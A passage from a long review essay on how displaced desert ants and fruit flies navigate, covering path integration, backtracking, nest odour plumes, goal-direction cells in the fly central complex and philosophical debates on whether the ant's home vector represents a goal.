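where **p** and **v** are arrows of length 1 in the directions given by path integration and by the view, and w(p) and w(v) are their weights. If the two directions are 90 degrees apart and the weights are equal, the ant heads exactly between them. If path integration has twice the weight, the ant heads only 27 degrees away from its vector.

Huber and Knaden point out that ants give path integration more weight when the vector is long, because a long vector indicates direction more reliably. If the ant's estimate of its position is 1 m off to one side, its course will be off by about 6 degrees when the nest is 10 m away, but by about 27 degrees when the nest is 2 m away. Position errors grow on longer trips, but usually not enough to cancel this advantage.

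A rule that gives the vector more weight the longer it is would be enough, so the ant doesn't have to calculate how reliable each cue is. A similar rule could widen the search after long trips.

### Going back the way they came

*C. fortis* ants that an experimenter catches at the nest entrance search evenly around the release point. Wystrach and colleagues tested about 730 *M. bagoti* ants from three nests, carrying each one in a dark tube to an unfamiliar place at least 50 m from its route. Unlike *C. fortis*, zero-vector ants that had just run home, whether east or west, set off in the opposite direction and kept going for about 2 m on average before they began a systematic search. Ants that had picked up food right beside the nest, without making a trip, set off in no particular direction.

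After a trip home with a bend in it, the backtracking ants headed back along the last leg rather than toward the feeder. An internal record of their latest direction of travel therefore seems to guide them.

The length of the remaining vector determined whether the ants used this record. Ants caught 4 m or 8 m from the nest followed their vector on unfamiliar ground, and ants caught 1 m from the nest backtracked. Ants caught at 2 m showed no common direction.

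A vector near zero was not enough to make ants backtrack. Wystrach and colleagues let ants run the first half of an 8 m route, carried them back to the feeder and let them run the same half again. This brought the ants' vectors to zero, although they had not come within 4 m of the nest. The experimenters then put the ants down for three to five seconds, either in the middle of the route or near the nest, before taking them to the test ground. Only those that had briefly seen the surroundings of the nest backtracked. Another group had seen these surroundings but still had 4 m of vector to run, and these ants followed the vector.

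If an ant has just been near its nest and suddenly recognises nothing, it has probably gone too far, because it knows the ground on the feeder's side of the nest much better than the ground beyond. Turning back gives it the best chance of reaching familiar ground. The ant is in effect responding to evidence that it is in the wrong place, and *C. fortis* does not seem to do this when it searches at a fictive nest. The ant need not work out where it is. Wystrach and colleagues suggest that views are most familiar near the nest, so it may only need to remember how familiar the last view was.

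*Multimodal interactions in insect navigation* links the difference between the two kinds of ant to their surroundings. Ants from featureless ground set off in random directions, while ants with experience of visually rich ground tend to backtrack. *Combining social and private information* reports that ants that follow scent trails also backtrack, but only when they have lost the trail.

### Blown away or carried away

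Ants can compensate for some displacements. Wystrach and Schwarz (2013), in *Ants use a predictive mechanism to compensate for passive displacements by wind*, found that *M. bagoti* ants blown away by wind had information about the compass direction of their displacement. Results were similar for ants from another nest and at another release site. It was not obvious how the ants could keep track of the direction while tumbling quickly through the air.

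It turns out that they record it before they leave the ground. As *How the insect central complex could coordinate multimodal navigation* describes, an ant facing a strong gust takes up a clutching posture just before the wind carries it off. In this posture it relates the direction of the wind to its sky compass. If *h* is the ant's compass heading and β (beta) is the angle, measured clockwise, from its heading to the direction the wind comes from, the direction to store is

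u = h + β

Suppose the ant is facing north-east, at 45 degrees, and the wind strikes it directly from the left, so β is −90 degrees. Then *u* is −45 degrees, or north-west. The wind carries the ant south-east, and after landing the ant can run north-west to get back to its route, whichever way it is facing.

This gives the ant a direction but presumably not a distance, since it takes no strides in the air and cannot know in advance how far the wind will carry it. The ant therefore couldn't correct its accumulator from the stored direction alone, but it can use that direction to head back towards familiar ground, where it can navigate by known views.

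An ant that an experimenter carries by hand has no comparable cues. It travels in a dark container, and no wind beforehand indicates where it is about to go. When such ants run to the fictive nest, they lack the information they would need to correct for the move, so their behaviour doesn't mean that ants are unable to take any displacement into account.

### Fights as a landmark

On ground with few fixed landmarks, an ant might also learn from ants it meets. Bollig and colleagues let *C. fortis* ants from a feeder 10 m from the nest run off their home vectors on a distant test field, then placed a ring 30 cm wide around each ant. For about a minute, 20 ants stayed alone in the ring, 20 met four nestmates and 20 met four ants from a foreign colony. The researchers then lifted the ring and recorded each ant's search by satellite positioning for 15 minutes.

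Meeting nestmates made no significant difference. Ants that had met foreign ants searched more widely, which Bollig and colleagues interpret as a loss of certainty about where the nest is. But these ants also walked faster throughout the 15 minutes, and across all the ants, faster walkers searched more widely. A fight could have widened the search by making the ant walk faster, without affecting how it uses its estimate of the nest's position.

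The second experiment tested whether ants remember where they have fought. For a day, ants from two nests fed and fought in a shared zone 10 m from one of the nests. The next day, the experimenters offered food in the same direction but let only ants from the nearer nest feed on it. They caught these ants at the feeder and let them run off their vectors on the test field. Ten ants then stayed alone in the ring, and ten met ants from the colony they had fought.

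If a fight reminds an ant of the feeding zone, the ant should now expect its nest to be 10 m farther on in the usual homeward direction. The ants that had met familiar enemies shifted their searches that way, and the centres of their searches were closer to the predicted spot than those of the other ants. A familiar landmark can make an ant recall a stored direction and distance in much the same way.

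With ten ants in each group, this is an early result. The comparison also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that any fight makes an ant continue in the direction it was running, whether or not it has fought in a particular place before. Testing this would require a group that met foreign ants in the ring but had not fought at the feeder. The ants in the first experiment would have suited this test, but the study compares only the width and speed of their searches.

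### When an ant follows the smell of a nest

Cylinders and cards only mark a nest, but the plume of carbon dioxide comes from the nest itself, which makes it the ant's closest equivalent to the heat that guides a missile. Experimenters near Menzel Chaker covered nests with identical round platforms, so that only smell could guide ants to the central opening. After meeting the plume, 71 per cent of ants found the entrance when the nest was their own, and 73 per cent when it was foreign. With no nest below, only 16 per cent reached the corresponding spot, but 62 per cent did when the experimenters released carbon dioxide there.

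An ant therefore can't tell from the plume whose nest it has found, and entering the wrong one can be fatal. Of 27 ants that entered a foreign nest, 13 died. Two of 20 foragers tracked by satellite crossed the plumes of neighbouring nests on the way home, and neither followed them.

*Flexible weighing of olfactory and vector information in the desert ant* (Buehlmann, Hansson and Knaden, 2013) summarizes a 2012 experiment on why homing ants ignore an odor plume. The experimenters caught ants at a feeder 20 m from the nest and released them on the same route, 2 m from the nest. When these ants reached the nest's plume, they still had 18 m of their home vector left, and most went past the plume. Ants from a feeder 2 m from the nest had no vector left at that point, and they followed the plume into the nest.

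Ants with a long vector still to run will follow some smells. Buehlmann and colleagues also trained ants to a feeder with biscuit crumbs 20 m from the nest, then put some of the same crumbs only 2 m out. Although the feeder was still 18 m away, 29 of 30 ants followed the smell. Only about half of 18 crumb-trained ants went to a dead cricket offered instead, compared with 25 of 27 ants trained with crickets. Stopping at nearer food does an outbound ant no harm, unlike stopping at a nearer nest, which may kill an ant on its way home.

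In 2026, Spehr and colleagues asked whether the length of the vector alone determines how ants respond to a nest's plume. They trained *C. fortis* to a feeder 12 m from the nest and let the ants run on a distant field before releasing them half a metre downwind of a nest. Over 90 per cent of the ants that had run only 2 m, and so had 10 m left, ignored their own nest's plume. Of the ants that had run the whole vector, 97 per cent followed the plume.

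A third group ran off the vector and then searched until they were 10 m from the centre of their search. By then their accumulators held a new 10 m vector pointing back to that centre. Seventy per cent of these ants entered their nest, whereas the first group had ignored the plume, which suggests that the vector's length is not all that matters. About a third of the ants in a similar group even entered a foreign nest, where the residents attacked them at once.

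Building up the new vector took about ten minutes in the sun and required an extra capture. To control for this, Spehr and colleagues kept other ants that still had 10 m of their original vector in small arenas for 10 minutes, one hour or two hours, then caught them again and released them by the nest. The plume was ignored by 80 per cent of ants after 10 minutes, 80 per cent after one hour and 76 per cent after two hours. The heat had killed 12 ants in the one-hour group and 14 in the two-hour group. The delay, heat and handling therefore cannot explain why searching ants respond to the plume.

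So signals from the real nest do steer the ant, and over the last half metre it can home much as a missile does. But whether the plume leads an ant into the nest depends on the ant's internal state. On the way home, the ant's vector determines whether it follows the plume. During a search, the ant follows the plume even with a vector long enough to make a homing ant run past.

Spehr and colleagues do not know whether an ant keeps separate vectors for the trip home and the search, or a single vector and a record of which of the two it is doing. Either way, the ant needs an internal state that distinguishes homing from searching, because the length of the vector does not distinguish them.

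## Cells that hold a goal direction in the insect brain

Behavioural experiments can show that some internal state steers an ant, but not which cells hold that state or in what form. To find out, researchers have to record from an insect's brain while the insect navigates. They have got furthest with the fruit fly *Drosophila*. They have mapped its brain's wiring and can breed flies in which a chosen type of nerve cell glows when active, or becomes active when exposed to light.

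Most of this work concerns the central complex, a group of structures on the midline of the insect brain. Some of its cells, called EPG cells, act as a compass. They form a ring, and at any moment only the cells in one part of the ring are strongly active. This patch of activity, called a bump, moves round the ring as a fly turns. Its position indicates the direction the fly is facing, which may differ from the direction it is trying to go.

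### Turning the world around a fly

Two 2024 studies in *Nature* examined how the fly's brain handles that difference. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) held each fly in place above an air-supported ball, which turned under its feet as it walked. When the fly turned, a blue bar on a curved screen moved across its view as the sun would. Hungry, warm flies often walk hundreds of body lengths at a steady angle to such a bar. The experimenters took this seemingly arbitrary angle as the fly's goal direction.

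While a fly keeps to its course, its heading and its goal direction are the same, so a cell that tracks one will also seem to track the other. The experimenters therefore made the bar jump by 90 degrees, as if the fly had suddenly turned, and held it there for two seconds. The fly often turned back to its old course. On those trials, the jump had changed its heading by 90 degrees but presumably not its goal.

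In 14 such trials with 5 flies, the bump in the EPG cells moved by about 90 degrees. The experimenters also recorded from FC2 cells, which lie in a part of the central complex called the fan-shaped body and have a bump of their own. In 17 trials with 7 flies, the FC2 bump on average stayed where it was. It could move quickly at other times, so it was not too slow to follow the jump.

In the fly, the estimate of heading changed in one set of cells while the goal direction stayed the same in another. Displacing an ant can't separate its target from its estimate in this way.

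### Moving the goal

To test whether the bump that matches the fly's goal also influences where the fly goes, Mussells Pires and colleagues gave the FC2 cells a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to activate them at one of two spots in the fan-shaped body, separated by about half its width. The full width represents a full circle of directions, so the two spots should have produced goals about 180 degrees apart.

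The headings that the flies took up differed by 166 degrees on average between the two spots. The headings overlapped more in ten control flies without the protein. The 16 flies with the protein tended to settle on one heading for each spot, whereas they should have kept going round if the laser had simply triggered turning. That heading differed from fly to fly, as expected if the goal is expressed in terms of the fly's own compass, because the compass bump for a given direction also sits in a different place in each fly.

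Flies that were standing still when the laser came on took longer to reach the new heading or were less likely to reach it. So the FC2 signal guides a walking fly but does not force it to turn. Researchers use a closely similar method on artificial networks, editing a network's internal activity and observing how its behaviour changes.

### From two directions to one turn

The heading and the goal are both compass directions, which the fly must convert into a signal to turn left or right. Cells called PFL3 produce this signal. The fly has 12 pairs of them, and in each pair one cell sends its output to the right side of the brain and the other to the left. Each cell receives a heading signal, as well as a goal signal from the FC2 cells. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* had already suggested this role based on the fly's wiring.

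The heading signal reaches the two sides with opposite shifts. The right-hand cells in effect receive the heading turned clockwise, and the left-hand cells receive it turned anticlockwise. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, use a shift of 67.5 degrees in their model. If *H* is the heading, *G* the goal direction, both measured clockwise, and φ (phi) the shift, a simple measure of how well each shifted heading matches the goal is

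R = cos(G − H − φ)

L = cos(G − H + φ)

and the turning signal is the difference:

R − L = 2 · sin φ · sin(G − H)

The fly turns right when this is positive and left when it is negative.

| Where the goal lies | R | L | R − L | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | None |
| 30° to the right | 0.79 | −0.13 | 0.92 | Right |
| 90° to the right | 0.92 | −0.92 | 1.85 | Right |
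| 30° to the left | −0.13 | 0.79 | −0.92 | Left |
| Directly behind | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 | None |

A real PFL3 cell does not compute a cosine of the difference. It adds its two inputs, and Mussells Pires and colleagues describe its firing rate as

f(cos(H − H₀) + d · cos(G − G₀))

where H₀ and G₀ are the heading and goal to which the cell responds most, and *d* sets the relative strength of the goal signal. The function *f* describes how input becomes firing, and it has to be curved. If firing rose in strict proportion to input, the contributions of cells all round the circle would cancel out, and the two sides would always be equal. Because *f* is curved, a cell fires disproportionately when both inputs are strong, so the side where heading and goal overlap more has the higher total. Westeinde and colleagues found that the goal affected how often the cells fired but not their underlying voltage,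 which suggests that the curve comes from the step that turns voltage into firing.

The activity of real PFL3 cells fits this account. When the cells on one side became more active, the fly tended to turn to that side about a tenth of a second later. Activating the cells on one side with a laser also made flies turn that way, except on 8 per cent of trials.

In the last row of the table, a fly facing directly away from its goal gets no signal to turn. Yet when Westeinde and colleagues made the bar jump by 180 degrees, flies turned at least as fast as after jumps of 90 degrees. They attribute this to another type of cell, PFL2, which is most active when the fly faces away from its goal. When they activated PFL2 cells chemically, the flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and flies that had been walking forward stepped backward. PFL2 cells therefore seem to make the fly turn faster,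 while PFL3 cells determine which way it turns. The researchers inferred each fly's goal from its course and did not alter the goal.

Flies sometimes ignored a jump of the bar. Westeinde and colleagues found that the voltage of the PFL2 and PFL3 cells changed more when a fly was walking steadily and corrected for the jump than when it was wandering and ignored the jump. They suggest that the brain can adjust the strength of the inputs to these cells. If so, a fly could keep the same goal direction but follow it only weakly, and an observer would find it hard to tell this fly from one with no goal. It is similarly hard to tell whether a captive ant that no longer runs home still has a goal.

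PFL3 cells pass their signal to a steering neuron called DNa02. According to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, this neuron also receives signals from the fly's senses of smell and temperature. So the same neuron can turn the fly towards an internal goal or towards the source of a smell.

### When the wind stops or a smell vanishes

In another experiment, Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at flies from a fixed direction for 30 seconds, and the flies turned into the wind. The experimenters then switched off the air and made the bar jump by 180 degrees. The flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from. Some did this for all six directions tested.

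Flies with silenced EPG cells still turned into the wind while it blew, but could not find its direction again after it stopped. A fly evidently does not need its internal compass to head into a wind it can feel. To keep to that direction once the wind has gone, it needs both the compass and a memory of the direction.

The experimenters also silenced about 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells in some flies. These flies kept to between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six directions than control flies did. The effect is small, but it is about the size the model predicts when the other PFL3 cells still work.

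More recent recordings come from flies following a smell. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) had flies walk in darkness, with a steady wind as their only outside cue to direction. Whenever a fly's steps brought it into a virtual corridor 5 cm wide, the wind carried the smell of cider vinegar. The flies followed one edge of the corridor, repeatedly stepping out of the smell and coming back.

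In six flies, the experimenters recorded the EPG and FC2 cells at the same time, using a narrower corridor that shifted when the fly left it. While a fly was outside the smell, its FC2 bump began to point towards the edge of the corridor several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing the FC2 cells made flies return to the corridor less often.

When the experimenters removed the smell during an excursion, flies travelled hundreds of millimetres in the direction that had previously brought them back to it. Like a displaced ant, they headed for something that was no longer there, but they did not stop and search around a particular spot. Siliciano and colleagues conclude that flies remember the direction of the edge but not its distance.

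The FC2 cells do not always signal a remembered goal. When the fly was inside the smell, their bump followed its heading. In the earlier experiments with the bar, the bump sometimes drifted even though the fly's goal seemed unchanged over a longer period. Mussells Pires and colleagues therefore suggest that the memory may be stored elsewhere, for instance in the strengths of the connections to FC2 cells.

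The bump of activity in FC2 neurons represents a direction to travel rather than the location of a destination. An ant on its way home must also keep track of how far it has left to travel.

### A circuit that adds up the trip

In *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017) proposed a circuit that could keep track of both direction and distance. They recorded from bees and found that cells registering the pattern of polarized light and cells registering speed from optic flow both send signals to the central complex. In electron microscope images, they then found cells with suitable connections for adding up these signals. The evidence that these cells do the adding is therefore anatomical, and the complete circuit is a model.

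In the model described in *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation*, the compass divides the circle into eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Memory cells for each direction add up the insect's speed, weighted by how closely its heading matches the opposite direction. The south-west memory therefore rises as the insect moves north-east and falls as it moves south-west. In a walking ant, strides would presumably supply most of the speed signal.

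For the ant that found food 8 m east and 6 m north of its nest, the home vector is (−8, −6). At one unit per metre, the memory for south-west is 9.9 units above its resting level, and the memories for west and south are 8 and 6 units above it. The memories for the three opposite directions are below the resting level by the same amounts, and the other two are about 1.4 units from it. Together the eight values form a wave that peaks at 37 degrees south of west, the direction home. The height of the peak is 10 units, which represents the 10 m distance home.

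While an experimenter carries this ant in a dark flask, the eight values do not change. After release, the steering cells compare the wave with the ant's heading, much as PFL3 cells compare a goal with a heading, and turn the ant towards the peak. Each metre the ant runs lowers the peak by one unit. After 10 m the ant reaches the fictive nest, and the wave is flat and no longer indicates a direction. If the ant wanders on, a new wave builds up that points back to this spot.

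*Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (2020) describes such a network running on a computer chip that imitates nerve cells. The simulated insect wandered at random, returned to its starting point when the network took over the steering, and then looped randomly around that point. Like the damped-pendulum model, the network has no separate stopping rule. A real ant's search widens, which random looping does not reproduce, so the ant presumably needs something more.

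For the trip home, this circuit also has no separately stored target. The wave in its memory serves as both the estimate and the goal direction. Cells like FC2 in a homing ant might therefore just pass on what the accumulator holds, so finding them would not show that the ant stores its nest as a target. In Le Moël and colleagues' extension of the model, however, a trip to food also requires a stored vector.

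### Cooling the vector

An ant's memory of its home vector has to change with every step, yet the ant can keep it for days. Cells may hold the vector by continually exciting one another. If so, anything that stops the brain's electrical activity should erase it.

Pisokas, Rössler and colleagues (2022), in *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory*, tested this by cooling ants that had a home vector. According to Hempel de Ibarra's *Insect navigation*, the team caught Australian jack jumper ants (*Myrmecia croslandi*) at the foot of the trees where the ants feed and cooled them for 30 minutes. The researchers explain in The Conversation's *The insect brain* that insects at 0°C fall into a coma and electrical activity in their brains stops. Once the ants had recovered, the team released them on unfamiliar ground, where they ran in the home direction but began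 to search too early.

A memory that depended on continuous activity should have disappeared completely, so Pisokas and colleagues argue that the ant stores the vector through some molecular change in its cells. Changes in connection strength could also store it. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) describes a version of Stone and colleagues' circuit that keeps the running sum this way.

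A single memory stored as coordinates could lose distance but keep direction if every value shrank by the same proportion, so the ants' loss of distance alone does not require two separate memories. If (−8, −6) loses 40 per cent of each number, it becomes (−4.8, −3.6), which is 6 m long and still points 37 degrees south of west. If each number shrank by 3 instead, the result would be (−5, −3), which is 5.8 m long but points only 31 degrees south of west. Pisokas and colleagues simulated several kinds of damage to an eight-part memory like the one in the model, and a proportional loss matched the ants' paths best.

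Dung beetles that shuttle between a burrow and a dung pile show the effect of a greater loss. In *Cold-induced anesthesia impairs path integration memory in dung beetles*, Yilmaz, Gagnon and colleagues (2022) found that cooling weakened the memory for distance before the memory for direction. Hempel de Ibarra reports that after ten minutes on ice, the beetles walked in the right direction but not far enough. After an hour, they set off in all directions. A proportional loss could explain this too, because once the values are small enough, random errors would hide the direction they indicate. It might also help explain why distance seemed to fade faster than direction in Ziegler and Wehner's captive ants.

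The stopping rule could explain the cooled ants' early stops, as it could the short runs of *M. bagoti*. If it does, their searches should drift on towards the fictive nest, whereas if the vector had shrunk, the searches should stay centred near the point where the run ended.

### What experimenters have not yet done in ants

Experimenters have changed the goal direction represented in a fly's brain and seen the fly take a new course. In displaced ants, researchers have only inferred a corresponding state from behaviour, anatomy and recordings in other insects. Researchers have also recorded from the brains of tethered monarch butterflies as they steered by a simulated sun. But according to *Emerging tools to advance neuroethology in butterflies and moths*, they cannot reliably find the same neurons in different butterflies, whereas fly researchers can do this in flies.

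The central complex is similar enough across insects that ants plausibly have a comparable circuit. But the fly experiments tested only walking direction, while a displaced ant also stops after a particular distance. Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that the same steering cells may guide insects to particular places, but their experiments did not test this.

A similar experiment in ants could separate the goal direction from the accumulator. Suppose an experimenter turned only the goal direction by 90 degrees for the first 3 m of a 10 m run home. The accumulator would still register those 3 m, so when the interference stopped, the ant should turn and run about 10.4 m to the original fictive nest. If the experimenter instead turned the vector in the accumulator by 90 degrees, the ant should run 10 m on the new course and search there.

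## Whether the displaced ant represents a goal

The fly experiments identify cells that hold a goal direction, but calling it a goal means taking a side in a debate about what makes behaviour goal-directed. Philosophers and scientists have disagreed about this since the 1940s. Some explain it by how the behaviour relates to things in the world, and others by what is inside the animal or machine. An ant that runs to an empty patch of salt and searches there for an hour is a hard case for the first group. The second group has to explain what makes the nest the ant's goal when the ant may have only a running sum of its own movements inside it.

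### Signals from the goal

Much of this argument goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which sought to define purpose by behaviour alone, so that the same terms would apply to animals and machines. Under its definition, behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks out its target is therefore purposeful, but a clock is not, because its movement has no such final condition, even though its designer had a purpose.

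Most of the examples Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow give in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" involve negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next. They hold that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal at some time. Yet they also describe purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to guide by sight once it has begun.

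These two claims are consistent only if the signals can come before the movement. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, but not during the strike. A homing ant would then also count as purposeful, because it was inside its nest before the trip and its accumulator started from zero there.

But unlike the snake, which cannot correct its strike, an ant that landmarks have led off course can still head for the end of its vector. The remaining error therefore controls its run, as in feedback. However, the ant works out this error from its own strides and the sky, and receives no signals from the nest along the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues treat control by error and signals from the goal as one thing, which is true of a torpedo, but error controls the ant's run without any signals from the goal.

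In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 paper on many points. He noted that a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones would show "behavior" under the paper's definition. He also read the paper as requiring only some mutual relation between object and goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to nearly everything they had written.

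A relation that loose is easy to find, even for a displaced ant. When the ant that had gone 8 m east and 6 m north stops running, it is 10 m from the place of release, in a definite direction. If its goal was to reach that spot, nothing is missing, but the ant would then have a different goal on every trip, because its vector depends on where it found food. We can say what the trips have in common only by mentioning the nest, where each run would have ended if nobody had moved the ant.

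### A goal that is not there

Later philosophers tried to define goal-directedness without requiring signals from the goal. Most of them settled on two features, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) describes in *The property of goal-directedness*. Behaviour is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances on the way. Ants on ordinary trips show both, since they get home from many feeding places and return to their course after a detour.

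Failed behaviour is a difficulty for accounts that define goal-directedness by feedback. Tugby recounts the philosopher Israel Scheffler's 1963 example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. No mouse is there to send signals, and the cat catches nothing that would show whether it was waiting for a mouse or a bird. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon that swims towards the stream where it hatched, although the stream has dried up. He concludes that feedback alone cannot define goal-directedness.

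The displaced ant fits this objection well. Its nest still exists, 50 m away in the example, but if nothing from the nest reaches the ant, the nest can't steer it, just as a dried-up stream can't steer a salmon. There is also much less doubt about the ant than about the cat, because anyone can see that the ant runs the same course it would have taken if it hadn't been moved.

The ant could still have any of several goals, such as reaching its nest or reaching a zero reading in its accumulator, wherever that brings it. Okasha discusses a similar question about plankton, which move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is constant light, while the function of the movement is something that goes along with constant light, such as a steady oxygen supply. Okasha thinks avoiding predators is a likelier function, but he accepts that goal and function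 can differ in this way. By the same reasoning, the ant's goal could be a zero reading, and the function of reaching it could be to get the ant home.

The ant's search counts against the view that its only goal is to reduce its home vector to zero. An ant with that goal would have achieved it at the end of the straight run, but the displaced ant keeps walking and repeatedly builds up a new vector. Something else must happen to end the trip, and in nature that is entering the nest.

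Some philosophers try to settle such cases by asking what the animal would have done in other circumstances. The cat would have pounced if a mouse had appeared, and the ant would have entered its nest if the nest had been at the end of its run, as undisturbed ants do every day. But Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream. Similarly, displaced ants would have searched beside a black cylinder that copied their nest mark, and some searching ants enter the nest of a foreign colony. It does not follow that the cylinder or the foreign nest was their goal.

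The test can also miss a goal that an animal does have. Tugby imagines that the cat's owner offers it salmon just as the mouse appears, so the cat loses interest in the mouse. Similarly, real ants that experimenters took from a feeder and released beside their nest entrance ran past the entrance, though they were presumably on their way home.

One could save the test by adding the condition that the ant would enter the nest if it had run off its vector. This works, but only by bringing in the ant's internal state, which defining goals by behaviour was supposed to avoid. Tugby doubts that anyone could list all such conditions in advance. A general condition, that the animal would succeed unless something prevented it, is true of anything. He explores a different view, that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems that explains what they would do, rather than consisting in what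 they would do. An ant could then keep its goal while failing to reach it, though an experimenter would have no new evidence about what the goal is.

### Guidance from outside

Some accounts of goal-directedness don't treat an animal's failure to reach its goal as a reason to look inside the animal for what guides it. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) argue that a larger surrounding field always guides a goal-directed thing. The sound of a ship guides a homing torpedo, and sunlight guides a sunflower as it turns. The field can bring the thing back on course because it is present wherever the thing wanders.

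One of their examples resembles the case of the displaced ant. A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the dung pile in as straight a line as it can, before other beetles can steal it. The Milky Way keeps the beetle on its line over rough ground. A defender of this view could reply that the displaced ant also has an external guide, the pattern of polarized light overhead. Moving the ant 50 m barely changes this pattern, so the ant still runs straight.

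The sky explains how the ant holds a course, but not which course it holds or where it stops. Ants going home and ants going out to a feeder run in opposite directions under the same sky. The ants that had followed the pillars home one more time than usual also ran in opposite directions under the same sky. The beetle only has to get away from the pile, but the ant has to reach a particular place, and the sky does not correct the ant's estimate of its position.

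McShea and Babcock do not count an old mechanical watch as goal-directed, because it runs fast or slow until somebody resets it, but they do count a watch that corrects itself using signals from a phone. The ant's sense of direction resembles the self-correcting watch. Its estimate of position resembles the mechanical one, at least until the ant enters the nest and its accumulator resets.

A better reply uses their point that what counts as "external" depends on the level considered. The molecular gradients that guide cells in an embryo are external to each cell but internal to the embryo. Likewise, a pattern of activity spread across an ant's brain could be external to the cells that steer the ant but still inside the ant. This lets the external theory account for the displaced ant, but it also removes most of the disagreement, because if the guiding field can be a state of the ant's brain,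 the theory no longer conflicts with the claim that an internal state determines where the ant goes.

The two sides also mean different things by "goal-directed". McShea and Babcock treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and count even a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl as slightly goal-directed. Other philosophers in this tradition added conditions to rule out cases like the ball.

### Being wrong about where the nest is

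One way to place the goal inside the ant is to say that it represents its nest's position, and that displacement makes the representation false. In the example, the accumulator puts the nest 8 m west and 6 m south of the ant. After the experimenter carries the ant 50 m north, the nest is 8 m west and 56 m south, so the vector is wrong by the distance and direction of the displacement. Running to a patch of salt is a mistake only because the vector is supposed to lead to the nest.

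Mistakes alone do not prove much, however, because far simpler things than ants make them. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) discusses blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptors for injury. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein they normally meet only where a blood vessel has been damaged. Hill and colleagues call such a cue a marker. They argue that mistakes are possible because markers, rather than the goals themselves, start and stop goal-directed activity. For example, a clot can form where there is no wound and block an artery.

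Platelet clotting can be called goal-directed without implying that platelets have a goal. If a misplaced clot doesn't show that platelets represent wounds, an ant at an empty spot doesn't by itself show that ants represent nests. The ant could start searching simply because its path integrator reads zero.

The case for representation therefore has to rest on something the ant has that the platelet lacks. The ant's vector can be wrong about direction, distance or both, and by any amount, whereas a platelet's response to collagen can be wrong about little more than whether there is a wound. Dhein explains in *How Ants Can Help Solve the Mystery of Intentionality* that a map can be about the Grand Canyon without intending anything, because its lines have a structure that corresponds to features of the canyon. The vector has some structure of this kind, since it lengthens as the ant walks away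 from its nest and turns as the ant circles the nest.

The ant also keeps the vector and uses it for more than one thing. Captive ants still had theirs after days without contact with the nest. The ant uses the same vector to get home, to centre its search and, combined with a stored reading, to reach a feeder. The vector also affects whether the ant follows the smell of a nest. Nothing comparable happens in a platelet between the marker and the clot.

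Correspondence alone does not explain why the displaced ant's vector is a false estimate of the nest's position rather than a true estimate of the empty spot's, because the vector does correspond to the spot. A common answer appeals to function. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, describes accounts in which a misrepresentation is something like a sign that fails to perform its function. Natural selection presumably favoured ants whose vectors led to their nests, so a vector that leads elsewhere fails to perform that function.

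A displaced ant can fail in this way without any fault, since its accumulator works as it does on any other trip. Garson also notes that if we explain representation by function, we cannot then explain function by representation.

Dhein doubts that evolutionary history captures everything ant researchers mean by "information". He points out that every measure of distance they have proposed, from energy use to leg movements, correlates with distance in a wide range of places, though selection alone would not require a proposed measure to do so. On this understanding, the accumulator carries information because walking changes it reliably almost anywhere, and an experimenter moving the ant is one of the few things that break the connection.

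Some philosophers will still object to saying that an ant has representations. Tugby finds it hard to see how simple systems could literally have inner representations. Okasha replies, in effect, that representations need not be conscious, and that cognitive science already attributes unconscious ones to organisms and their parts. The dispute is then partly about what a state must do to count as a representation. The home vector qualifies if a state need only vary systematically with the ant's position, be capable of error, and guide behaviour through its relation to that position.

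### Maps and simpler routines

Wehner is mainly sceptical of representations richer than a home vector. In 1996, Wehner and colleagues distinguished three things that people might call a map. An ant could remember a sequence of views along a route. It could attach a vector to each familiar place and combine these vectors to find new routes. Or it could have the equivalent of a topographic map, with familiar places and routes arranged in a single frame of reference. They call this third kind a metric map and trace the idea to the psychologist C. R. Gallistel. They accept that ants may remember routes in the first way, but they found no evidence for either of the other two in ants or bees.

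One of their experiments shows how easily ants can seem to use a map. They took zero-vector ants from a nest among low shrubs and released them 15 m away, and the ants found their way back. Ants from another nest in similar surroundings also found the nest, though less efficiently. They had never been there before, so they could not have had a map of the place. Wehner and colleagues explain that both groups moved to make the scene look more like the one they remembered around their own nest.

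In another test, researchers released the same ants twice at the same place, once with a home vector and once without. The ants used landmarks to get home when they had no vector, but when they had one, they followed it and ignored the same landmarks. An ant that had placed the vector and the landmarks on one map should have noticed the conflict and corrected its vector. In later experiments, some ants set off in a direction between those given by the vector and the view, but an ant can average two directions without a map.

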